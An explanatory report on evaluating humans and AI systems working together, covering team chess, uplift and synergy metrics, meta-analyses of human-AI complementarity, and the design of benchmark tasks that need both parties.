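# Testing Scientists and AI Systems Together: Joint Work as an Evaluation Format

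## What a joint evaluation is and why it was proposed

A joint evaluation is a test in which a human and an AI system work on the same task and the pair gets a score for the result. Most tests of AI leave the human out. In an ordinary physics benchmark, a language model receives a question about the energy levels of an atom in a magnetic field, for example, and a program compares its numerical answer with a stored one. A physicist might instead spend an afternoon with the same model on a calculation for a paper. The physicist picks an approximation and the model expands the integrals. The physicist notices that the formula breaks down when the field goes to zero, the model finds a dropped factor of two, and by evening they have a result the physicist would defend in a seminar. The benchmark measures how often the model answers such questions correctly, but not whether the model made the afternoon's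 work faster or whether a less careful physicist would have published the wrong factor.

The benchmark's hit rate is a *solo score*, a model's score when it answers with no human involved. The afternoon would become a joint evaluation if somebody fixed the task beforehand, limited the time and tools, and scored the result. Some authors prefer to call this a "centaur evaluation", from the chess term for a human and a computer playing as one side. The *transcript* is the full record of what the human and model said and did during the task.

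### What such a test needs

The name "centaur" for these tests comes from a position paper, which argues for a proposal rather than reporting experiments. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) urged machine-learning researchers to test more of their systems on tasks that humans and AI solve jointly. In the simplest version, which they describe in a summary for lay readers, many people do the same writing or coding task with different models, and the evaluator compares the outcomes. According to their project page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the design requires a human, an interface and a scoring rule, and can also include a transcript.

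An evaluator has to decide who the human participant is and how much training they get. The evaluator can hire from a crowd-work platform, let each team bring its own person, or have a language model play the human's part. It is possible to recruit many crowd workers and test them under the same conditions, but few of them could do the physicist's calculation. A team that brings its own expert can attempt real research, but the model's score then partly reflects the expert's talent.

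The interface determines what the physicist and the model can each see and do, and how they submit an answer. The physicist might have only a chat window, or a shared notebook in which the model runs code, and may or may not be allowed to search the literature. A model that does poorly through a chat window might do well in the notebook, so a joint score always applies to the model and the interface together.

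The scoring rule covers the outcome and, if the designers wish, the process and the resources used. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want explicit budgets for minutes of human time and for tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and they treat the pair's performance as a function of both. Without a budget, a leaderboard would rank a pair that took a week alongside a pair that took an hour.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends using transcripts to diagnose failures and to teach other people better ways of working. In research, transcripts can also help identify who contributed what. If the physicist's formula is right, for example, only the transcript can show who caught the missing factor.

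### The precedent of team chess

Chess players tried the format long before anyone proposed it for language models. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled the question that followed: "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" In June 1998, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player could use a computer during the games and had an hour per game, and the six-game match ended 3–3. Between 2005 and 2008, online "freestyle" tournaments let anyone enter with any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first one in a field that included grandmasters.

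The evidence from freestyle games is mixed, although people still tell that story as proof that a human plus a machine beats either alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used a 2013 chess program to analyze 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by computers playing alone in the same years. The human-computer teams matched the program's top move more often, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. But their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the computers. The computers that outdid them came mostly from one set of test matches with slower time limits, so extra thinking time may explain some of the difference.

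Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed the same players through ordinary chess, team chess and tournaments between engines (chess programs) that humans had selected and tuned. Chess skill predicted results in ordinary chess, but not once engines were involved. Results then depended on skill at working with engines, which was unrelated, or even negatively related, to chess skill. Anyone who recruits eminent physicists for a joint evaluation should probably also find out how well they work with a model.

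Then the engines got much better. The clearest record is in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards (2023) described the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, after winning the 32nd world championship. Edwards used to win by out-researching opponents. In one game, a 2014 opening book recommended castling on move 21, and so did the engines of the time, because it kept an extra pawn. But the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a won endgame, which was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Such discoveries became very rare once programs built on neural networks arrived. Edwards took the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

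*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the results of the next final, the 33rd championship, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and ended with 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins followed the death of one competitor, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, and the 10 players who gained those points shared the title.

The draws suggest that humans no longer add anything to the engines, but they do not quite prove it. Every player in the final had an engine, so no game tested a human-engine pair against an engine alone. Also, if perfect play leads to a draw, as most players believe, two very strong sides will draw whatever their humans add. A 2017 freestyle tournament allowed a more direct comparison because engines could enter by themselves. An engine won, and the best human-computer team came third. This is only one event, but it supports the same conclusion.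 Science has no known limit beyond which better work stops improving the result, and it is hard to say how far the evidence from chess applies to it.

### The case for the format

Haupt and Brynjolfsson have three complaints about solo tests. One is that the tests saturate. Once models do very well on exam-style questions, the leaderboard no longer separates a good model from a better one. This is true, but adding a human does not solve the problem. If a model alone gets every question right, a person working with it can do the same by copying its answers. Joint tests help because they make longer and messier tasks possible.

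Their stronger objection is that a test with no user can hardly measure whether a model is helpful, whether it copes with follow-up questions, or whether a person can check its output. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) also want credit for a model that asks a clarifying question, shows where it is unsure, adapts to what its partner already knows, and leaves that partner understanding more. Current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, so a model that flagged its own doubtful step would have saved the physicist an hour but received no credit for it on the benchmark.

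They also point out that some evaluations already work this way. Tests of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon are in effect tests of a human with a model, because the danger is what a person could do with the help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that evaluating the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. I see nothing in their argument that limits this to harmful work, so testing the AI alone should also underestimate what people can do with it in useful work.

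The remaining complaint is about how benchmarks influence what developers build. Kulveit and colleagues call the habit of declaring a problem solved when a system alone beats a human baseline the "Replacement Paradigm". They argue that developers work towards the tests they have, so tests of this kind steer them towards products that do a person's job rather than products that make the person better at it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, economists who want human labour to stay valuable, make the same argument. Kulveit and colleagues share that aim and also expect joint tests to bring out cooperative abilities in the models directly.

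The link from a test format to the labour market is the least secure part of the case. It is mostly conjecture because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, economic models seldom examine how leaderboards and benchmark design channel research. A joint score could even backfire, since a developer might raise it with a model that does everything while the human watches. As a partial remedy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring not only the team's output but also what the human learned, whether the human relied on the model when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong, and how smoothly the two recovered from misunderstandings.

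Their sketch of a first test shows how this would work, though for software rather than science. Participants would fix real bugs from open-source projects. Some would work alone and others with an AI, either live or by passing work back and forth. The AI would also attempt the bugs by itself. The evaluators would count the repairs and test participants without AI on a separate set of problems before and after the session, to see whether their own skill had grown. Neither position paper reports results from a test of its own, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists its evaluations as still in preparation.

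### The objections

Joint evaluations take more time and money than solo benchmarks. A solo benchmark can run overnight, but a joint evaluation requires ethics approval, recruitment, scheduling and pay for participants, and the developer may have released another model by the time it is over. To ration human time, Kulveit and colleagues propose using solo benchmarks for basic screening, simulated partners while a design is still changing, and real participants when a system approaches deployment.

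*CentaurBench*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, is an existing example of the simulated stage. In seven tasks from real jobs, an assistant model writes advice for a weaker model, which then does the work. This is cheap and repeatable, but it measures how well the advice suits another model rather than a person. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated people probably show less bias, fatigue and variety than real people, and would not let them replace real participants in a final assessment.

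Reproducibility is harder to achieve. People differ in skill, motivation and strategy, so a second laboratory with different participants may get a different result. The standard remedies come from experiments on human subjects: larger samples, fixed protocols, a clear description of who took part, and designs in which each person works under more than one condition. These suit crowd workers better than scientists, because perhaps only a few dozen people can do a given research calculation, and someone who has done it once can't come to it fresh under a second condition. Kulveit and colleagues single out skill at working with AI as a particularly important source of variation, and they would start by finding a way to measure it. Its importance fits what Krakowski and colleagues found in chess.

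Kulveit and colleagues answer six objections, but they don't address the possibility that strong models will make the human irrelevant. By late 2026 this had become the most serious objection. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician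 Kit Yates describes the Riemann proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics.

A human did take part in the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that they worked as real partners earlier on and that the human mattered less as the work advanced, much as in correspondence chess. If the task is to produce a correct proof, the human's share of the work may well fall to zero.

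A joint evaluation can detect this if the AI also attempts the task alone. If the pair does no better than the model, the human has added nothing to the score. Whether the human adds anything also depends on what counts as the task. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof for human readers, but the attempt ran past 250,000 unreadable pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes, observed that nobody yet knows *why* the theorem is true. Terence Tao had already argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting one, which includes explaining it, refereeing it and finding its proper form. To test whether a model helps with that work, an evaluator could ask a mathematician to spend a week with the model and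 then explain the argument to a colleague. The evaluator could not predict from a solo score how that explanation would go.

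## Comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the pair

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 problems like the physicist's calculation. Physicists working alone solve 30 of them, a model working alone solves 50, and physicists working with the model solve 65. Each condition is an *arm* of the study. The pair's score of 65 is hard to interpret by itself, and the evaluator could reasonably compare it with either of the other two scores.

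The Stanford Digital Economy Lab relates the three scores through a production function, the tool economists use to connect what goes into a process with what comes out:

Y = f(K, L)

Performance on the task is Y = f(K, L), where K is the compute budget (such as the number of tokens the model may use) and L is the minutes of human time. The human alone scores f(0, L), the AI alone scores f(K, 0) and the pair scores f(K, L). *Uplift* is the pair's gain over the human alone, and *synergy* is its gain over whichever party does better alone.

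Uplift = f(K, L) − f(0, L) = 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35

Synergy = f(K, L) − max[f(0, L), f(K, 0)] = 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15

If the pair solves only 45 problems, uplift is still 0.15, so the physicists do better with the model than without it. But synergy is −0.05, because the model alone solves five more problems than the pair.

### What a missing arm hides

Without the AI-alone arm, the second result looks like a success. The physicists solved 30 problems on their own and 45 with the model, and nobody can see that the model alone would have solved 50. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that few early studies of generative AI measured performance at all, and those that did tended to report only the human alone and the pair. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that such a comparison can't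 show whether the AI's work added to the person's or replaced it.

Leaving out the human-alone arm causes the opposite problem. Suppose physicists would score 0.70 alone, the model scores 0.50 alone, and the pair scores 0.65. The model has made the physicists worse, but without the human-alone arm, the study would show only that the pair beat the model. Most comparisons of experts and AI don't test the pair at all, so readers can only guess how well the two would do together.

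Uplift is sometimes the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of decisions that law, ethics or safety requires a person to make, where using the AI alone is not an option. For most other purposes, people who praise human-AI teams mean synergy, since without it they would just use whichever of the two performs better alone.

The arms also need the same budgets and comparable problems and people, usually through random assignment. If the physicists had an hour per problem when working with the AI, they should have an hour when working alone. The right budget for the AI alone is less obvious. With ten times the tokens it might reach 0.65 too, and tokens may cost less than physicists. For this reason the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also asks for the marginal value of each resource, which is the change in the score from one more minute of human time (∂f/∂L) or one more token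 (∂f/∂K).

The marginal value of a minute can differ a lot from the average value. Sixty minutes of a physicist's time raised the score from the model's 0.50 to 0.65, or 0.0025 per minute. If 70 minutes would raise it only to 0.66, each of the last ten minutes would add 0.001. An evaluator can't find this difference by testing the human alone, the AI alone and the pair at a single time limit, and has to run the pair at a second time limit as well.

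Small samples make synergy look slightly worse than it is. The evaluator subtracts the higher of the human-alone and AI-alone scores from the pair's score, and when scores are noisy, the higher one is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

### The record up to 2023

The historical baseline is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found 106 experiments that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the pair. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested several conditions, so the meta-analysis covers 370 effects. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

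On average, the pair did better than the human alone (positive uplift, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (negative synergy, g = −0.23), as in the example where the pair scores 0.45. The uplift figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing uplift were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

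The pair did better than either the human or the AI alone when the human was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments produced both outcomes with the same interface and the same pool of participants. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, while the AI scored 73% and the pair 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds in photographs, while the AI scored 73% and the pair 90%.

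In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This hypothesis would explain why the birdwatchers did better with help from a weaker AI, while the review readers did worse than the stronger AI did alone.

The −0.54 may not apply to today's models, even though they outperform experts on many tasks, for two reasons. First, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments predate frontier language models, that many used simple classifiers, and that results varied enormously between experiments. Second, about 85% of the effects came from tasks where people chose from a fixed list of answers. Tasks where people created something, which are closer to research, had positive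 synergy on average (g = 0.19), although with only 34 effects this could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

### How a pair comes to beat both parties

When the human and the AI each give an answer and the human then decides, the pair scores the same as either would alone on every question where the two agree and the human keeps the shared answer. Any synergy must therefore come from the questions on which they disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the conditions for synergy on yes-or-no questions. The pair must outscore both the AI alone and the human alone. The first requires the human to overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly, and the second requires the human to give way to it rightly more often than wrongly.

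They then checked seven medical datasets. Clinicians made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's, then gave a final answer. In several of the studies, the AI was simulated. The last two columns count the cases in which clinicians kept their own diagnosis when the AI's was different.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Rightly overruled AI | Wrongly overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
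| Knee lesions, MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns, ECG | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding, endoscopy video | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammatory lesions, capsule endoscopy | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy video | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |

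All seven rows fit the pattern from the meta-analysis. The pair did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone where the clinicians were stronger, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

Clinicians in the four failures seem to have deferred to the AI too little rather than too much, although Campagner and colleagues call these failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. By their counts, the knee study had 284 cases in which the radiologist was wrong and the AI was right, and the radiologists kept their wrong diagnosis in 238 of them. They gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. In the other three failures, too, clinicians stuck to most of the mistakes that the AI could have corrected.

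The X-ray study has the largest gain but also the oddest data. In 26 of its 288 decisions, the clinician's first answer matched the AI's, but the clinician then switched to the opposite answer, which was right in 10 cases and wrong in 16. A choice between the clinician's answer and the AI's can't explain these switches, because the two answers were the same. The result therefore probably needs to be repeated in a larger study before anyone builds on it.

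### The either-correct bound

An evaluator who has tested the human and the AI only separately can still estimate how much the pair could gain by choosing well between their answers. The highest accuracy they could reach this way is the *either-correct bound*, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right alone.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, provide a case from research judgement. They took published management papers and reduced each to a short pitch containing the research question and the theory, without results or names. The task was to say which of four tiers of journal had published the paper. The AI was a combination of two language models that they had trained on earlier papers and the tiers of the journals that published them. The human side was a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial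 board members, whose answer to each pitch was the majority vote. The panel tied on 31 of the 120 pitches, which left 89:

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 24 | 32 |
| **AI wrong** | 13 | 20 |

The AI was right on 24 + 32 = 56 pitches (62.9%) and the experts on 24 + 13 = 37 (41.6%). At least one of them was right on 24 + 32 + 13 = 69, so the bound is 77.5%. The 13 pitches that only the experts got right account for the entire 14.6-percentage-point gap between the bound and the AI alone.

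The 77.5% figure is hypothetical, because the experts and the AI never worked together. Gong and colleagues say it doesn't come with a rule for choosing between them. Such a rule would have to pick out those 13 pitches without losing too many of the 32 that only the AI got right. The experts' confidence wouldn't help, because they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Luck also inflates the bound. With four tiers, somebody guessing at random would be right on about 8 of the 33 pitches that the AI got wrong, which would put the bound for the AI and this guesser at about 72%. The experts were right on 13 of those 33, only about 5 more than guessing would give, and with numbers this small even that difference could be chance.

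Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether automatic rules could improve accuracy by choosing between human and AI answers. They collected 3,957 questions of the kind people face when overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. The upper bound for choosing between their answers was 78.0%. Most of the rules chose based on how confident each source was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the better single source. Even this result favours the rules, because for each combination it uses the rule that did best on the test questions.

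The bound applies only when the pair chooses between the answers each member reached alone. A physicist and a model working together can also reach an answer that neither had. In the running example, if the physicists and the model fail independently, both fail on 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 of the problems, and the bound is 0.65. To score 0.65 only by choosing, a pair would have to choose correctly every time. A pair with that score more likely also solved some problems that both had failed alone, and an evaluator could check this in the transcripts.

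### Shared errors

Two parties answering the same questions seldom fail independently. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the failures of humans and models, and 0.60 between those of two models from different companies, where 0 means no connection. A person is therefore a more useful second opinion for a model than another model is.

Still, if the physicists and the model in the example shared errors to the degree that 0.41 indicates, the bound would drop from 0.65 to about 0.56. Choosing between their answers could then gain at most 6 problems in 100, instead of 15.

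Working together can make people's errors overlap more with the AI's. In one condition, the committees saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before choosing. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the people became less useful as a check on the model. Shi and colleagues didn't design this comparison to isolate the effect of the assistance, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. If the effect is real, a bound calculated from solo answers overstates how much the pair can still gain once people have seen the AI's answer.

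Shared errors matter even more when people don't know how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses a perfectly rational scientist in this position, who predicts the result of an experiment using one estimate from experience and another from a language model. The scientist can easily ask the model about hundreds of experiments and compare its answers with their own, but running the experiments to find out who was right is expensive. The scientist therefore knows how the two sets of estimates relate, but not how closely the model's estimates follow the true results.

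Byun and Wilder ask when the scientist can give the model's estimate some weight and be *sure* of doing better than without it. In the simplest version of their model, the condition is:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the scientist's estimates that is error)

Here δ is the lowest covariance the scientist considers possible between the model's estimates and the truth, and γ is the highest covariance the scientist considers possible between the model's errors and the scientist's own. If γ is zero or negative, meaning the errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, any positive δ makes it safe to put a small weight on the model's estimate. If γ is positive, a small weight is safe only when the model's estimates follow the truth closely enough or the scientist's own estimates contain enough error. For example, if δ is 0.5 and error makes up one-fifth of the scientist's estimates,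 γ has to be below 0.1.

A model that makes the same mistakes as the scientist will often confirm them. A scientist who knew exactly how good the model was could correct for this and would benefit from any new information it provided. A scientist who is unsure how good the model is might correct too much or too little.

Byun and Wilder then compared human and language-model predictions in data from forecasting and social science, and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. They also test only for uplift, meaning that the scientist does better with AI help than alone, which is an easier standard to meet than synergy.

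If uncertainty about the AI is part of the problem, people should do better when they can find out how reliable it is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the Vaccaro data and found somewhat higher synergy in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. The original meta-analysis had found no overall effect of explanations, perhaps because it averaged over these two situations. The evidence is tentative because it compares different studies rather than people within one study. In research, such feedback may take months to arrive, but an evaluator could replace some of it by telling participants how the AI scored alone on similar problems.

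### Groups of people and groups of models

Shared errors also affect what counts as "the human" and "the AI". Most comparisons so far involve one model and either one person or a small committee. But science is a group activity, and a group may contribute more than its average member.

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 73 researchers (13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students from a range of disciplines) and 25 language models to predict patterns in academic writing. One task was to name the features of a paper, such as its field or its authors' likely gender, that best predict whether it discusses racial inequality, and to say whether each feature is associated with a higher or lower chance of doing so. The correct answers came from a statistical analysis of a large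 set of papers. Scores ran from −1 (completely opposed) to 1 (perfect agreement), and random answers would average 0.

Individually, people and models did about equally well, averaging 0.411 and 0.416 respectively. Li and colleagues then pooled the predictions within each group. Pooling raised the human score by 0.173, to 0.584, and the AI score by 0.059, to 0.475.

The human group was larger, but its advantage persisted when Li and colleagues compared randomly drawn groups of equal size, from 2 to 25 members. The more likely cause is diversity, because averaging partly cancels mistakes that differ between members but keeps the ones they share. Human predictions were on average 86% more varied than those of the models, and more varied groups gained more from pooling. Repeated runs of a single model would probably vary even less than 25 different models did, although Li and colleagues didn't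 test this.

The human advantage didn't extend to every task. For papers on gender inequality, individual models outscored individual people (0.624 against 0.578), and the pooled human score was only slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance. In a harder version, people and models judged how pairs of features combine to predict discussion of racial inequality. The models averaged 0.400 and the people 0.128. Pooling helped people more, but they still trailed, at 0.348 against 0.528. When the harder question was about gender inequality, both groups were close to random, and diversity helps a group only if its members know something about the question.

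Li and colleagues suggest that several scientists working with one strong model might do better than a group of only people or only models. They did not test mixed groups, so this is a prediction. To test it, an evaluator would need to compare the mixed team with a pooled group of people and a pooled group of models. An evaluator who compared the team with the average individual would credit the AI with a gain that the scientists could have had by consulting each other.

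### Separating skill alone from skill with AI

Uplift also says nothing about which people gained. It depends on the problems too, since a set of very hard problems leaves everyone near zero and a set of very easy ones leaves no room to improve. Item response models, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions, help with both difficulties. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

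P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) extended this idea by giving each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with an AI (κ).

In the running example, a physicist with θ = −0.85 has a 30% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0 alone and a 65% chance with the model, where κ = 0.62. On a problem of difficulty 2, the chances are about 5% and 20%. The uplift drops from 0.35 to 0.15 even though the physicist and the model work together as well as before, while the gap between κ and θ stays at 1.47.

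Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. People did 29 percentage points better with GPT-4o and 23 points better with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but in this report's terms they are uplift, because they are measured against the human alone.

The two abilities were distinct. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a statistical model with two abilities per person predicted the data clearly better than a model with one. The difference was about five times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. People who were good alone still did best overall with AI, unlike in team chess, where skill at the game itself stopped predicting success. Weaker people gained the most from AI.

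Theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and thinks, predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. Riedl and Weidmann's explanation is that people with this skill are better at judging what information the AI has and lacks, and give it what it needs.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* argues that the participants didn't simply pass on the AI's answers. If they had only been copying, those who gained most on questions the AI could solve should have had no particular advantage on questions it couldn't, but the two gains were strongly correlated (0.80). The correlation does suggest that the better collaborators were doing more than copying, but it doesn't show how large the gains were on the questions the AI couldn't solve, where a human contribution would matter most.

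The main obstacle to using this method for scientific work is the amount of data it needs. Each person has to answer some questions alone and others with the AI, and many people have to answer the same questions. Otherwise a high score could reflect either ability or easy questions. This is feasible with 667 people and short reasoning puzzles. With a dozen physicists who each attempt two or three research calculations, the estimates of θ and κ would be too uncertain to rank anyone.

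## Choosing problems for a human and an AI to solve together

A quick way to test physicists working with a model is to give each pair questions from an existing benchmark, which already has an answer key and published solo scores. But a good benchmark question gives the solver all the details of the problem, so the physicist has no information about it that the model lacks. The physicist can help only by knowing more physics, reasoning better or catching mistakes.

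The slower way is to build tasks for pairs from the start and decide what each party must supply. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does this with a problem-solving task in which a person and a model have to work out what they both understand as they go. The paper then checks the task in an online study with people.

### A recipe for tasks that need both

The clearest recipe so far comes from programming, not science. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CentaurEval*, set two conditions for a task:

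P(AI solves the task alone) ≤ θ

(average score of the pair) − (average score of the human alone) ≥ δ

Here θ is a cap close to zero and δ is a minimum gain. To meet the conditions, they added complications to ordinary algorithms. Vague requirements, diagrams and old undocumented code would make the model fail, while repetitive work, unfamiliar algorithms and a 60-minute limit would hold back a human without AI.

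One task is a variant of Clickomania, a puzzle game in which the player clears matching blocks from a grid and the rest fall into place. The instructions don't specify what happens when a column empties, only that the game should match an older program supplied with the task. That program is correct but far too slow. Working alone, the model copied the program's method and ran out of time. A participant recognised the old program as a distraction and steered the model towards a simpler strategy. The model then suggested an improvement and wrote about 200 lines of code.

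Luo and colleagues wrote 45 templates that can each generate many versions of a task. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 20 versions of each template, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 10 each. They kept a template only if no model solved more than one version. This screening enforces only the first condition. Two experts judged whether the tasks called for human interpretation, but nobody measured the gain over the human until the main experiment.

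In that experiment, 45 students and recent graduates each did two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot:

| Arm | Attempts | Solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 90 | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| AI alone (Claude Sonnet 4) | 450 | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| Human with AI | 90 | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

The pairs solved 28 tasks and the people alone solved 17 (p = 0.007). Most of the gain came from the harder tasks. The number solved rose from 2 to 7 out of 30 on the hardest third, and from 11 to 13 on the easiest third.

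Uplift and synergy are both 12.2 percentage points here, because the AI alone scored almost nothing. The entry rule makes this nearly inevitable, since people who can solve some of the tasks will outperform an AI that can solve hardly any. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs tend to beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human is the stronger of the two. *CentaurEval* therefore shows that there are tasks on which pairs do better than either party alone, but it can't show how common they are in programming, let alone in science.

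Luo and colleagues interpret the AI's near-zero score as a limit in models' "higher-order reasoning". But three of the five models in the AI-alone arm had also been used to screen the templates, which were kept only if those models scored low. The other two, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, did no better, but they were older models. Some of the difficulty also comes from the wording, which Luo and colleagues deliberately made verbose so that language models would struggle to parse it. Real research problems are often vague, but they are seldom padded on purpose. Without the padding, one of the tasks is a fairly standard exercise in counting the numbers up to a given limit that read the same backwards in binary.

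The arms also had unequal budgets, with the pairs using an average of 2.2 million tokens per task and the AI alone using 0.5 million. This probably matters little, since Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 3.11% of the tasks even with ten attempts at each. A bigger worry is that some people in the human-alone arm may have been out of practice at coding without AI. Luo and colleagues required participants to be proficient without it, but about 84% of them used language models for coding every day.

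### Selecting questions that the model got wrong

*CentaurEval* at least let the models try each template many times before including it. If an evaluator tries each question only once, a model may fail by chance, and its later success with a human partner may be wrongly credited to the human.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions on any given attempt. An evaluator runs the model once, discards the 300 questions it solves and keeps the other 700 as questions that AI can't answer. The AI-alone score on those 700 from that run is 0% by construction. The evaluator then gives the 700 questions to people who ask the model again and copy its answers. The model solves 30% of them, or 210, so the pair appears to beat the AI by 30 percentage points, although the people have contributed nothing.

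Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model can never solve half of the 1,000 questions and solves the other half 60% of the time. If the evaluator keeps the questions that the model fails once, 500 impossible questions and 200 solvable ones remain. The model solves 120 of these 700 on a second attempt, so the false gain is 17 points. If the evaluator keeps only questions that the model fails five times in a row, about 5 solvable questions remain among 505, and the false gain falls below 1 point.

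Repeated screening works less well if the model has the same 30% chance of solving every question on each attempt. Of 1,000 such questions, about 168 would remain after five failures in a row, and the model would still have a 30% chance of solving each of them on the next attempt. Keeping only questions that the model solves at most once in 20 attempts deals with this case by rejecting more than 99% of them.

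The error has shown up in a large benchmark. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected expert-written questions and rejected those that leading models could answer. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which human reviewers narrowed to 2,500. Yet models scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on the final set. Phan and colleagues attribute this to "inherent noise in model inference", although some of the higher scores may come from models that were not used in the screening.

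Even on easy questions, one failure is weak evidence that a model can't do something. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks most people find simple. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions.

### A zero score on Humanity's Last Exam

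*OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a platform for human and AI researchers, includes a small joint evaluation on ten of the exam's computer science and AI questions. Ten PhD-level participants each answered five questions alone and five with GPT-5, giving 50 answers per condition. GPT-5 alone got none of the questions right. *OmniScientist* reports that the pairs did significantly better than the people alone, but it shows the two scores only in a bar chart.

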